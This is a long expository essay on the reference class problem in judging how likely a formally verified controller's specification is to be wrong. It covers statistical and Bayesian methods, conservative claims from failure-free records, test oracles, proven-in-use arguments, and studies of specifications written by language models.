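The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented a puzzle about a rodeo at which most spectators had not paid. In a version by Bolinger, 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid. Ten were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians.

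We can work out from the numbers in this case whether Alfred paid, although philosophers use it to show that statistics can conflict with nothing to decide between them. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he paid. If eleven people had paid, Alfred might or might not have been one of them. It is therefore worth checking whether the totals for the wider classes limit what can be true of their overlap, though usually they don't.

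*Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) recommends using the past cases that share every feature correlated with the outcome. Franklin discusses a New York court that had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on seven earlier trips. The court used the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, but there was no reason to think this was relevant to the amount.

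This works if enough cases share all the relevant features. If not, Franklin says the problem is unsolved. His example is Jones, a Texan philosopher, in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires and nobody has any figures for Texan philosophers. The verified shutdown controller raises the same problem, with less extreme numbers.

Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, proposes an answer. Take every pair consisting of one verified system and one shutdown controller, and keep only the pairs that match, meaning that both systems have an error or neither does. With the figures in the table, 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs have two errors and 160 × 70 = 11,200 have none. The new controller is in both classes, so it can be paired with itself, and it obviously matches itself. Among the matching pairs, the share with errors is 1,200 / 12,400,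 or 9.7%. Thorn argues that the assessor should adopt this figure, because the set of matching pairs is more specific than either of the original classes. In general, if the two rates are r and s, his formula is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

For Jones it gives 50%, which seems reasonable. For the controller, the result is lower than both of the original rates. Thorn regards this as a merit, because if each of two features makes an outcome more likely than not, having both should make it likelier still. The same reasoning applies in reverse to rates below 50%. But it assumes that 50% is the neutral point, so rates of 20% and 30% both count as evidence against an error. Two classes with error rates of 1% would give a combined figure of about 1 in 9,800, which a supplier could use to claim that a system meets its safety target.

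Whether 20% is good news depends on what is normal. John Pollock's earlier method takes this into account by including a base rate, u:

rs(1 − u) / (u(1 − r − s) + rs).

If u is 50%, this gives the same answer as Thorn's formula. If u is 40%, the share for all safety-critical software, the controller's probability of error is 13.8%. If u is 10%, it is 49%, because both features then raise the probability of error. Thorn objects that Pollock takes the base rate from the set of all objects. Very few objects are gun owners, for example, so the base rate is close to zero and the results are extreme. With a base rate of 1%, two classes at 50% combine to give 99%. Thorn also objects that Pollock's method makes one almost certain of the true frequency in the overlap, even though the known frequencies barely constrain it.

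These are fair objections to Pollock's version, but they don't make 50% the right neutral point. An assessor could take the base rate from safety-critical software instead of from all objects, though that means choosing another reference class.

A referee pointed out a different weakness in Thorn's proposal. One can also form triples of one verified system and two shutdown controllers, and keep those in which all three match. The new controller matches itself here too, and the answer falls to 4.4%. Thorn replies that if group size has some upper limit, then for any such set there is an even more specific one that restores the original answer. He says he knows of no direct and compelling argument for a limit, but argues that without a limit every inference from a frequency to a single case would fail.

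Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would conclude more cautiously that the probability is between 20% and 30%. Even that range may be too narrow, because the figures in the table are consistent with a rate above 30% for verified controllers. Most errors in shutdown controllers may come from misunderstanding the chemistry, which verification may do little to prevent, and the people who choose to verify a controller may be those with the most complicated plants.

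### Choosing between two proposals

Lawyers face a version of this problem, since each side proposes the reference class that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will want to compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of the disease, while the defendant will want to compare her with other smokers.

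Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing how complicated a curve to fit to data. A very narrow class is like a curve that wiggles through every point. It fits chance variation in the data, so it predicts badly. A very broad class is like a straight line fitted to points that follow a curve. Statisticians have scoring rules that balance fit against complexity, and Cheng suggests using them to compare the classes proposed by the two sides in a court case. He thinks finding the best possible class may be impossible, but says a court doesn't need it.

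Suppose the controller's supplier argues that the team should have its own error rate, and the regulator argues for a single rate for all 200 verified systems. Akaike's information criterion, a common scoring rule, adds 2 for each rate estimated from the data and subtracts twice the logarithm of the probability of the observed outcomes under the model. Lower scores are better. The single rate scores 202.2, and separate rates for the team and for everybody else score 202.4. The regulator's single rate is therefore slightly better by this criterion, and it gives an estimate of 20%.

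If the team had made five of the 160 clean systems instead of four, the model with separate rates would score 201.9. The criterion would then favor the supplier as the reference class, and the estimate would drop from 20% to 0%. One clean system should not make that much difference. The criterion also relies on a large-sample approximation, and four or five systems are too few for it.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. Under the Bayesian information criterion, another common rule, the penalty for each extra rate grows with the amount of data, and the team would need twelve clean products before the supplier scored best. Franklin, replying to Cheng, accepts Akaike's criterion as a respectable option but says it is arguably not well grounded in theory. He doubts that a preference for simple models is justified where things are likely to be complicated, as in economics. Specification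 errors seem likely to be complicated too.

Cheng's method is useful for rejecting a reference class that somebody has drawn too conveniently, but less so when nobody argues for the other side. For example, a supplier who prepares a safety case alone can choose both of the classes to be compared.

### Predictions by the thousand

The problem is less serious for insurers and hospitals, which make predictions about thousands of people. A hospital might have two models that predict which patients will need to come back within twelve weeks. The models use different features, and each is right on average for every group the hospital has thought to check, but they often disagree about individual patients.

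Roth and colleagues proved that the hospital can reduce these disagreements. It can collect the patients for whom model A's prediction is higher than model B's by more than some margin, say 5 percentage points, and check how many of them came back. Suppose A predicted an average of 30% for these patients, B predicted 10%, and 12% came back. Then A was too high by 18 points for this group, and the hospital can subtract 18 points from A's predictions for it. If B had been further off, the hospital would have corrected B instead. It then does the same for the patients for whom B's prediction is higher, and repeats the process until large disagreements are rare.

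The process has to end, because each correction reduces one model's squared error by at least a certain amount, and squared error can't fall below zero. Both models end up at least as accurate as they were at the start. The amount of data needed depends on how closely the models have to agree, but not on how much information the hospital holds about each patient. If the models are already fairly good, the hospital would need on the order of 34,000 cases to bring them within 5 points of each other on 95% of patients.

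The studies that searched whole verified systems for specification errors covered eleven systems, and nobody has searched 34,000. Benchmark collections contain thousands of small specifications, and one could reconcile two models of those, but whether they are relevant to a plant controller is the question at issue.

More data would not fully solve the problem for a single system either. Models that agree on 95% of cases may still disagree on the controller. To settle that disagreement with more data, the assessor would need outcomes from a group of similar cases, but the controller is the only verified shutdown controller. Two models could also give the same 20% estimate for the controller and both be misleading.

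Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against a common view that a risk score means the same thing for everyone if it is calibrated within groups. A score is calibrated for women and for men if, for example, a fifth of the women who score 20% turn out to have the outcome, and so do a fifth of the men who score 20%. Hu's objection is that actual people belong to many groups at once. Similarly, a score of 20% could be right on average for the verified systems that get it and for the shutdown controllers that get it, but wrong for systems that are both.

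### Four clean products

None of the rules so far makes good use of the team's record. Reichenbach's and Salmon's rules leave it out. Cheng's gives it no weight until there is a fifth product, and then uses only that record. Thorn's formula gives an answer of zero if either of its rates is zero.

Thorn (2017) considers an assessor who has precise figures for a broad class but only imprecise ones for a narrower class inside it. He argues that the broad figures often support a precise estimate for the narrow class, so the assessor doesn't need to choose between the two classes. Statisticians commonly make such estimates by pooling.

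To do this, the assessor starts with a range of beliefs about the team's error rate, centred on the 20% for verified software. These beliefs can conveniently be described by a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* and mean *a* / (*a* + *b*). This is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* faulty products and *b* clean ones from this team. Each faulty product observed after that adds one to *a*, and each clean product adds one to *b*.

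Beta(1, 4) has a mean of 1/5, or 20%. After four clean products it becomes Beta(1, 8), with a mean of 1/9, or about 11%. Beta(10, 40) also has a mean of 20%, but after the same four products it becomes Beta(10, 44), with a mean of 10/54, or about 19%.

Both assessors used the same broad class, narrow class and data, but they gave the broad class different weights. The new estimate is a weighted average of 20% and 0%, and the weight on the 20% is (a + b) / (a + b + 4), which is 5/9 for the first assessor and 50/54 for the second. The estimate would be close to 0% if a + b were close to zero, which would treat the team's products as the whole reference class, and close to 20% if a + b were very large, which would ignore the team's record. Choosing the weight is therefore another way of choosing the reference class, but on a continuous scale instead of from a few separate options. Carnap's parameter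 for how quickly beliefs should follow observed frequencies has the same function.

Pooling is still an improvement, because a fifth clean product changes the estimate only slightly, and because the weight reflects a claim about how much teams differ that people can debate. Beta(1, 4) implies that teams differ a lot: about one in five has an error rate below 5%, and one in sixteen has a rate above 50%. Under Beta(10, 40), nearly all teams have rates between 10% and 32%. An assessor could compare the records of many teams to try to find out which is closer to the truth.

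But telling the two distributions apart would take a lot of records. Suppose that the 200 verified systems came from 50 teams, with four systems each. Under Beta(1, 4), we would expect 25 teams to have no errors and three or four to have at least three. Under Beta(10, 40), we would expect 21 teams to have no errors and one or two to have at least three. Chance alone could easily produce differences of that size.

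How much the choice of weight matters depends on the decision. Both 11% and 19% are far above the 1 in 10,000 that Rushby hoped an assessor could reach for the formal statements, so a regulator who wanted that figure could not get it from this record with either weight. But if a second, independent review of the specification is worth its cost only when the chance of an error is above 15%, the choice of weight determines whether to pay for the review.

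The calculation also treats the controller as the team's fifth product. If the first four were compression libraries, an assessor might reasonably give them less weight than if they were controllers for other kinds of machinery, even though the count of no errors in four products would be the same.

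## How much can failure-free similar systems tell us about a new one?

The imaginary team's four products counted as clean because researchers had searched them thoroughly. Real suppliers can seldom offer that evidence. They usually have operating records instead, and argue that because their earlier systems ran for years without failing, the next one should too. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) models this argument mathematically to show how much confidence a failure-free record can justify. Zhao, whose thesis contains an earlier version of the model, describes it as extending work that Littlewood and David Wright published in 1997.

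The model estimates the probability that a system is perfect, and so will never fail. This is relevant because most of the doubt that remains after a proof is about the specification.

### Perfect systems and lucky ones

Zhao and colleagues treat a development process as a source of systems, each with its own probability of failure on demand. Some systems are perfect, meaning that this probability is zero. An assessor hopes to learn from past systems about the share of the process's systems that are perfect, which Zhao and colleagues call θ.

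In the simplest version of the model, all the imperfect systems have the same probability of failure on demand, π. If failures on different demands are independent, an imperfect system gets through one demand with probability 1 − π and through n demands with probability (1 − π)^n. So a new system can pass n demands in two ways. It can be perfect, which has probability θ, or it can be imperfect but lucky, which has probability (1 − θ)(1 − π)^n. The sum of these is the probability that one system passes. If the process produces k systems independently and each of them faces n demands, the probability that all k pass is

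[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)^n]^k.

This is the likelihood, which measures how well each possible value of θ accounts for the clean record.

Suppose that imperfect systems fail on one demand in 1,000 and that each past system has faced 10,000 demands. An imperfect system then has about one chance in 22,000 of passing them all, so the likelihood of k systems all having clean records is very nearly θ^k, where θ is the probability that a system is perfect. For ten systems, this likelihood is 35% if θ is 0.9 and 90% if θ is 0.99, so ten clean records are 2.6 times as probable under the better process. For fifty systems, the likelihoods are 0.5% and 60.5%, a ratio of 117.

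### The least favourable beliefs

To draw a conclusion about θ, an assessor has to combine the likelihood with prior beliefs, but few people can say how probable they find every value of θ from 0 to 1. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs, which many complete probability distributions will satisfy. The method finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion given the evidence, and the assessor reports that conclusion. If the model and the stated beliefs are right, the result can be too pessimistic but not too optimistic.

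In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out an early version for a single program. They had come across engineers who reasoned that if they were 99% confident that a program failed on fewer than one demand in 100,000, they could treat a failure rate of one in 1,000 as certain. But in the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the program fails on every demand. The probability of failure on a random demand could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about one in 100. To justify one in 1,000, the engineers would need to be slightly more than 99.9% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000.

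In the main example that Zhao and colleagues give, an assessor sees a 5% chance that θ is below 0.9 and another 5% chance that it is between 0.9 and 0.99. That leaves 90% for values of 0.99 or more. The worst-case distribution puts the first 5% only just below 0.9, where it accounts for a clean record as well as it can. The other two amounts go at exactly 0.9 and exactly 0.99, where they account for it as badly as they can. After ten clean systems, the doubt that θ reaches 0.9 is

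0.05 × 0.349 / (0.10 × 0.349 + 0.90 × 0.904) = 2.05%,

where 0.349 and 0.904 are the likelihoods for 0.9 and 0.99. Fifty clean systems would cut the doubt to about 0.05%. The table gives results for other records, including some in which imperfect systems fail much less often.

| π | Similar systems | Clean demands each | Doubt that θ reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | none | none | 5% |
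| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 4.96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 4.80% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.29% |

When π is one in 1,000, 10,000 demands per system expose nearly every imperfect system, so a hundred times as many make almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the number of systems seems to matter more than the number of demands. That is true only if imperfect systems fail often enough for somebody to have seen a failure. When π is one in a million, an imperfect system has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 demands, and even fifty failure-free records are nearly worthless as evidence until each covers hundreds of thousands of demands.

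Fifty similar systems would also be hard to find. Nobody builds systems just to evaluate a development process, so an assessor has to use those that already exist. Zhao and colleagues think that a company with a product line, or with several generations of protection systems, would have a modest number, probably well short of fifty. Formally verified systems are even rarer, and the eleven that researchers searched for specification errors came from several teams.

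Even fifty failure-free systems support only a weak conclusion, because a θ of 0.9 still means that one system in ten is imperfect. The doubt that θ reaches 0.99 falls much more slowly, from 10% to 7.1% after ten systems and 5.3% after fifty. It can never fall below 0.05/0.95, or 5.26%, because the worst-case distribution now puts 5% probability just below 0.99, and no record can distinguish that from 0.99 itself. Rushby hoped for a probability of imperfection of around one in 10,000. Even an assessor who could tell for certain whether each past system was perfect would need about 30,000 perfect systems in a row to show with 95% confidence that the process is that good.

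### Good news that raises doubt

Imperfect systems don't all fail equally often, so Zhao and colleagues also allow any mixture of failure probabilities among them. They prove that only one more number then matters. This number, R, is the probability that a system from this process is imperfect but still passes all n demands. A new system passes with probability θ + R, and k systems all pass with probability (θ + R)^k.

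Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that θ is at least 0.9 and 95% sure that R is at least 0.09, then learns that ten similar systems have failure-free records. In the worst case, the assessor's probability that θ is below 0.9 rises from 5% to 5.67%.

The worst-case distribution contains three kinds of process:

| Belief before | Perfect | Imperfect but pass | Fail | Chance that ten all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
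| 5% | just under 90% | just over 10% | none | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | none | 10% | 35% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |

Only the process in the top row falls short of 0.9, but it also best explains ten clean records, because nothing it makes ever fails the demands. Its probability therefore rises from 5% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05 × 0.349 + 0.90 × 0.904), which is 5.67%. More clean records would increase this doubt further, to 8.4% after fifty clean systems and 89% after five hundred, by the same formula.

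The reasoning is sound, but the assessor's starting beliefs lack detail. Because the assessor gave only one figure for θ, the worst case can be one in which every candidate process makes perfect systems at practically the same rate. The clean records then give no information about that rate and show only that the imperfect systems rarely fail. An assessor who also believed that some processes were much better than others might find that the same ten records reduced the doubt. Given only the two stated beliefs, the doubt could be at most 5.67%.

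Zhao and colleagues repair the model by asking the assessor for two more inputs. The first is a second figure for θ, such as a 5% chance that it lies between 0.9 and 0.99, so that some of the candidate processes are clearly better. The second is a ceiling on R, on the grounds that every real process sometimes produces an unreliable system. In one of their examples, the ceiling is 0.06, and the doubt falls from 5% to 3.5% after ten failure-free systems and to 0.8% after fifty. But if the ceiling is 0.0999, ten failure-free systems again raise the doubt, to 5.2%.

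They imagine a nuclear regulator and a plant operator negotiating over these figures. The operator starts with a 5% doubt about θ and the regulator with 10%. The two disagree most about the ceiling on R, which the operator puts at 0.0091 and the regulator at 0.098. After fifty similar systems with no failures, the operator's doubt falls to 0.05% and the regulator's rises to 11%.

The argument therefore depends on how many imperfect systems could handle the demands without anyone noticing their errors. That could include most systems with specification errors. Early testing is likely to reveal an error that affects ordinary demands, so the errors that remain in a finished, verified system probably concern rare conditions, such as a dead sensor.

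Watching only the new system does not avoid the problem. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) considered an assessor who is 50% confident that a program is perfect and 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The worst-case confidence in perfection never rises above 0.5/0.99, or 50.5%, however many demands the program then handles without failure, because its failure rate may be too low to show. If the assessor believed that the program was either perfect or failed at least once in 1,000 demands, 10,000 demands without failure would raise 50% to more than 99.99%. Zhao and colleagues don't think that belief is reasonable, and neither would most engineers. Spreading the assessor's beliefs smoothly over small failure rates seems more sensible and gives them 78%, but that figure depends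 largely on the shape they chose for the spread.

### When the judge may be wrong

A person or a program has to check whether each response to a demand was right. In testing, it is usually a program, called a test oracle. Bishop and colleagues note that 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, but only if the oracle is never wrong and the tests represent actual use.

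A British defence standard recommended that safety arguments have two independent "legs", roughly so that one could make up for doubts about the other. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), Littlewood and Wright examined an idealised case in which one leg was a series of clean tests with an oracle that might be faulty, and the other was a proof against a specification that might be wrong. They found that in some circumstances, more clean tests gave *less* confidence that the probability of failure was small.

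A made-up example, much simpler than theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose that the pressure controller has passed its proof and an assessor sees three possibilities:

- With 90% probability, the specification is nearly right, and the controller fails on one demand in 10,000. The oracle would notice.
- With 5% probability, the specification is badly wrong, and the controller fails on one demand in 100. The oracle would notice.
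- With 5% probability, the controller again fails on one demand in 100, but the engineers built the oracle from the same wrong specification, so it accepts every wrong response.

After 500 clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the controller is good rises from 90% to 94.4%, because a bad controller with a working oracle would almost certainly have failed by then. Confidence is down to 87% after 10,000 clean tests and 47% after 30,000. Even a good controller should have failed about three times in 30,000 tests, so the absence of any reported failure suggests that the oracle is broken.

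If the good controller were perfect, it would pass every test too, so confidence would level off at 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, rather than fall. It would not reach certainty, because no number of tests can rule out the possibility that the oracle shares the specification's mistake. The assessor would do better to give the oracle some responses that a chemical engineer who hasn't read the specification considers dangerous, and see whether it rejects them.

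### What makes two systems similar

The population model requires that the process produce the past systems and the new one independently. Behind such a model is the judgement that the cases are alike enough for their order and identity not to matter, which statisticians call exchangeability. An assessor who would give more weight to the team's latest product than to its first does not regard the products as exchangeable.

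Zhao and colleagues admit that this usually has to be argued informally. They would find the claim quite convincing for a product line in which the same team used the same tools and methods, with budgets and deadlines set in a similar way. Any differences in quality would then come from chance events that nobody could have observed in advance. They would find it less convincing for a broader class, such as all programs of a certain size that companies wrote to a certain standard, because an assessor who looked a little harder might find systematic differences between those companies. Some companies may be worse at reporting failures, and the systems that came to the assessor's attention may not be typical.

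This advice works less well for specification errors. Products in a line resemble each other partly because engineers copy things from one to the next, including requirements and clauses of the specification. If the clause about dead sensors was missing from the original, it is probably missing from all of them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that fifty products share one specification and only a mistake in it could make them imperfect. Then either all fifty are perfect or none is, so for learning about θ they count as one system that has met 500,000 demands. In the earlier example with π at one in 1,000, they would reduce the doubt that θ reaches 0.9 from 5% to 4.6%, rather than to 0.05%.

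Real product lines lie somewhere between these figures, and an assessor could estimate roughly where by checking how much of each specification is new. But the more of a specification the engineers rewrote, the weaker the claim that the system is similar to the others, even though it counts more as an independent case.

If one product runs in many plants, an assessor can treat each plant as a separate case, which might make k quite large. θ is then the share of plants in which the product never fails. Zhao and colleagues suggest this for standard components, but point out that the result does not fit Littlewood and Rushby's rule for multiplying the figures of two channels. The rule requires the verified channel's probability of imperfection in this particular plant, but the record gives it only for a plant chosen at random.

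### No worse than the old one

Often there is only one earlier system, and engineers are replacing it with one they believe to be better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked how much evidence the old system's record provides about the new one in that case. Their assessor claims, with a stated confidence c, only that the new system is no worse than the old one, not that the two are similar.

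Suppose the old controller is known to fail on one demand in 1,000, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. The worst-case probability that the new controller fails on its next demand is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about one in 90. The 1% doubt contributes about ten times as much to this figure as the old controller's failure rate does.

Failure-free tests on the new system quickly rule out the possibility that it always fails. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 demands without failure, the worst-case figure for the new system is 0.00104. With further failure-free demands it levels off at 0.001, because the worst case allows both systems to fail on exactly one demand in 1,000. If the assessor is also 50% confident that the old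 system was perfect, the figure is much lower, falling to 0.000037 after 10,000 failure-free demands.

They also found that an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one can be far too optimistic if they start with the same beliefs about both and then update on the new system's tests, even though this may seem cautious. Suppose that the old controller was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one demand in 100. If the assessor starts with those beliefs about the new controller, its expected probability of failure after 1,000 clean tests is about four in ten million. But suppose that the engineers' improvements would have turned a one-in-100 controller into a one-in-1,000 controller. An imperfect new controller would then have a 37% chance of passing the 1,000 tests, whereas an imperfect old one would have had almost none. The expected probability of failure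 after the tests is now about 2.7 in 10,000, more than 600 times as high.

Formal verification may well change systems in this way. If it removes the errors that cause frequent failures and leaves some that cause rare ones, the verified system is safer than its predecessor, but the same number of failure-free demands is weaker evidence that it has no errors.

The claim of improvement can also be false. Littlewood and colleagues mention a component that is more reliable than the one it replaces when judged against its own specification, but makes the whole system less reliable because the specification misdescribes what the system needs. The assessor has to allow for this in c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has put a number on such a confidence.

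### Proven in use

The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system is used in a new environment. The inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket had a good record, and engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which broke up on its first flight in 1996. Littlewood and colleagues describe the mistake as a false belief that the new environment was no worse than the old one.

Engineers call a system "proven in use" when they cite its past operation as evidence that it is reliable. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) defends a strict reading of this requirement. It describes a client who asks an assessor to approve an operating system for critical work because it has run for about 100 million hours without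 a relevant failure. The standard calculation requires only 30 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence in a rate below one failure per ten million hours, so the record looks more than long enough.

Ladkin and Littlewood's main objection is that the calculation treats operation as a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure. A running system keeps information in memory, so its behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started. The only plausible trial is therefore a whole run from start-up to shutdown, and its input is the full sequence of what the system received, with its timing. The same sequence will hardly ever occur twice. For the calculation to hold, future sequences would have to come from the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood say they don't know how anyone could show that in practice.

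The objection is less serious for a controller that returns to the same starting state after every demand, as many protection systems do. But the distribution of demands still has to be identical, and they insist that "very similar" is not good enough. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, and in that mode it no longer does its normal job. The maker's records leave out maintenance because it isn't normal use. If a new plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though the plant's conditions differ from the recorded ones in only one respect.

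In another of their cases, the developers of a moderately critical program assured the assessors that they had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Failure-free operation with GPS available, however long, would not have revealed the dependence.

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) think it is not unreasonable to call the standard's condition too severe. A small change in a system or its use can make it much less reliable, but this is rare, so the old system's record should still be some evidence about the new one. They propose that the assessor state how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and explain why. The basis for this confidence is strong if engineers add an independent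 monitor that can also shut the plant down, because any demand on which the new system fails to shut down should be one on which the old system would have failed too. The basis is weaker if a better process produced the new system, since a good process occasionally has a bad result.

This seems better than refusing the evidence altogether, at least for modest claims, because requiring identical conditions would rule out nearly every real record. But a stated confidence is only as reliable as the assessor's knowledge of what could differ, and the people who believed that the program didn't depend on GPS would presumably have stated high confidence. For a claim of one failure in ten million hours, even a 1% chance of having missed such a dependency would outweigh the rest of the calculation.

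### Failures nobody saw

All these calculations start from a count of failures, and Ladkin and Littlewood list perfect detection among the conditions for using them. Every failure must have been noticed and recorded, including any that another fault concealed. In their example, a faulty sensor briefly reports a spike in temperature and the safety function fails to respond, but nothing happens because the temperature was normal all along. An operator who saw no harm might not record the failure.

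Specification errors are especially easy to miss in this way, because people commonly use the specification to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose the weakened vessel, which bursts at 75 bar, is unsafe above 70, but the specification requires a shutdown only above 80. The reading rises to 72, the controller does nothing, and the pressure falls again. The log shows correct operation. Each such episode should count as a failure, but it enters the record as a demand handled correctly, or not as a demand at all. In the model, the controller belongs in R because it is imperfect but passes.

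Adding the proof to the operating record does not help with specification error, and Zhao's model of proof evidence leaves out the possibility that the engineers intended the wrong behavior. The program, the proof, the oracle and the log can all be consistent with one another even if the engineers are wrong about the vessel.

Other errors leave no trace because the conditions that would expose them never arose. Suppose the controller's specification doesn't cover a dead sensor, and a sensor is dead on one demand in a million. If ten similar controllers have the same omission and have each handled 10,000 demands, there is a 90% chance that none has met the problem. With fifty such controllers the chance is 61%, so they would more likely than not all have clean records despite the omission.

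Even those records are larger than a plant could supply. A controller that has to shut the plant down once a month would need more than 800 years to meet 10,000 demands, so nearly all the demands in such a record would have to come from a simulator. Simulated demands include only the conditions somebody thought to simulate. If the engineers never thought of a dead sensor, it will be missing from both the simulator and the specification, and the controller will pass no matter how many demands they run.

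## Does the past record apply when AI writes the specification or is the system being verified?

People wrote the specifications for all eleven whole systems that researchers searched for errors. Language models now write specifications too, and some researchers want to verify AI systems themselves. An assessor could reasonably apply the past record to a pressure controller whose specification was written by a model, because only the author has changed, but reject it for an AI that acts in the world, because that specification has to describe something none of the eleven tried to describe.

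### From English to a formal contract

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verifier for programs that manage their own memory. It needs a contract for each function, stating what must be true before and after the function runs, and many hints for finding the proof. Each model received every function in three forms, one with an English description of the intended behaviour and two that already contained a formal contract. VeriFast verified 31.4% of the 2,727 outputs.

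The researchers manually repaired failed outputs for 50 of the functions and logged 1,652 errors. About 23% were syntax or type errors, 71% were gaps in the hints, and 6% were logic errors. These percentages are weak evidence about specification error because they describe failed proofs in outputs that the verifier had already rejected.

It is more useful to compare each contract with what the input had asked for. The models made 4% of the contracts weaker than intended and changed another 3% in some other way. Of the 116 weakened contracts, 114 came from English descriptions. The models weakened 12.5% of the contracts when they started from English and 0.1% when they started from a formal contract, so most of the risk lay in turning an intention into a formal statement.

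Even the 12.5% is less certain than it looks. Two people judged each contract independently, and they disagreed more than 275 times across the 909 outputs that started from English, because the descriptions were ambiguous. The figure also includes outputs that failed to verify, whereas an assessor needs the share of wrong contracts among those that passed. About 224 of the 909 passed, so between none and half of them could have had a weakened contract.

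A contract can also be wrong because its precondition is too strict. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code in Lean, includes a task that takes a list and a number k, where k can be as large as the number of distinct elements in the list. A model wrote a precondition requiring k to be strictly smaller than that number. A program proved against that contract could do anything when the two are equal.

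In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write Dafny specifications for existing code. They gave the highest grade to a verified output whose specification was stronger than a reference specification. But language models had also written the references, so the grades don't measure how often a specification missed what a person wanted.

### Same model, different instructions

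"Specifications written by AI" may be too broad a reference class, because one model can produce very different results depending on how people use it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting verified programs from the same model, Claude Opus 4.7.

In one experiment, the model received instructions reused from an earlier project. On a set of 164 small programming problems, with ten attempts at each, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier checked properties like termination but not whether the answer was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. That figure may leave out some sensible postconditions, since an engineer can write one without referring to a named definition. The model probably omitted postconditions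 because it imitated the example in the instructions, which had none.

The other method used seven cooperating agents and rejected any component whose postcondition didn't refer to the specification. On two sets of problems in the language Rust, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. A faulty translation into Rust or a bad test could explain some of those failures, so these are not rates of specification error. Of 1,316 verified programs that also passed the tests, only 535, or 41%, passed a stricter set of checks that included running the postcondition on right and wrong answers.

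All of this came from one model. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified. Here the phrase covers both a program with a full contract and one with no postcondition. An assessor who knows only that Opus 4.7 wrote the specification knows less than one who has seen the instructions and the checks.

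### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest project so far avoided most of the difficulty of writing specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs large amounts of unusual data.

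The proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses to call the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they concern whether each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. They apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automatically converted the existing tests into specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. While doing so, it found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

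This gives the specifications an unusual kind of check. Engineers had written the tests for another purpose and had been running them, so they had a fair chance of noticing a test that made no sense before anyone tried to prove anything about it. The property is also simple enough to state in a sentence, but it leaves out most of what a library is for. A decompression library that returned the wrong file would satisfy it unless a test happened to compare the output with the original, and the property guarantees nothing about a function that no test calls.

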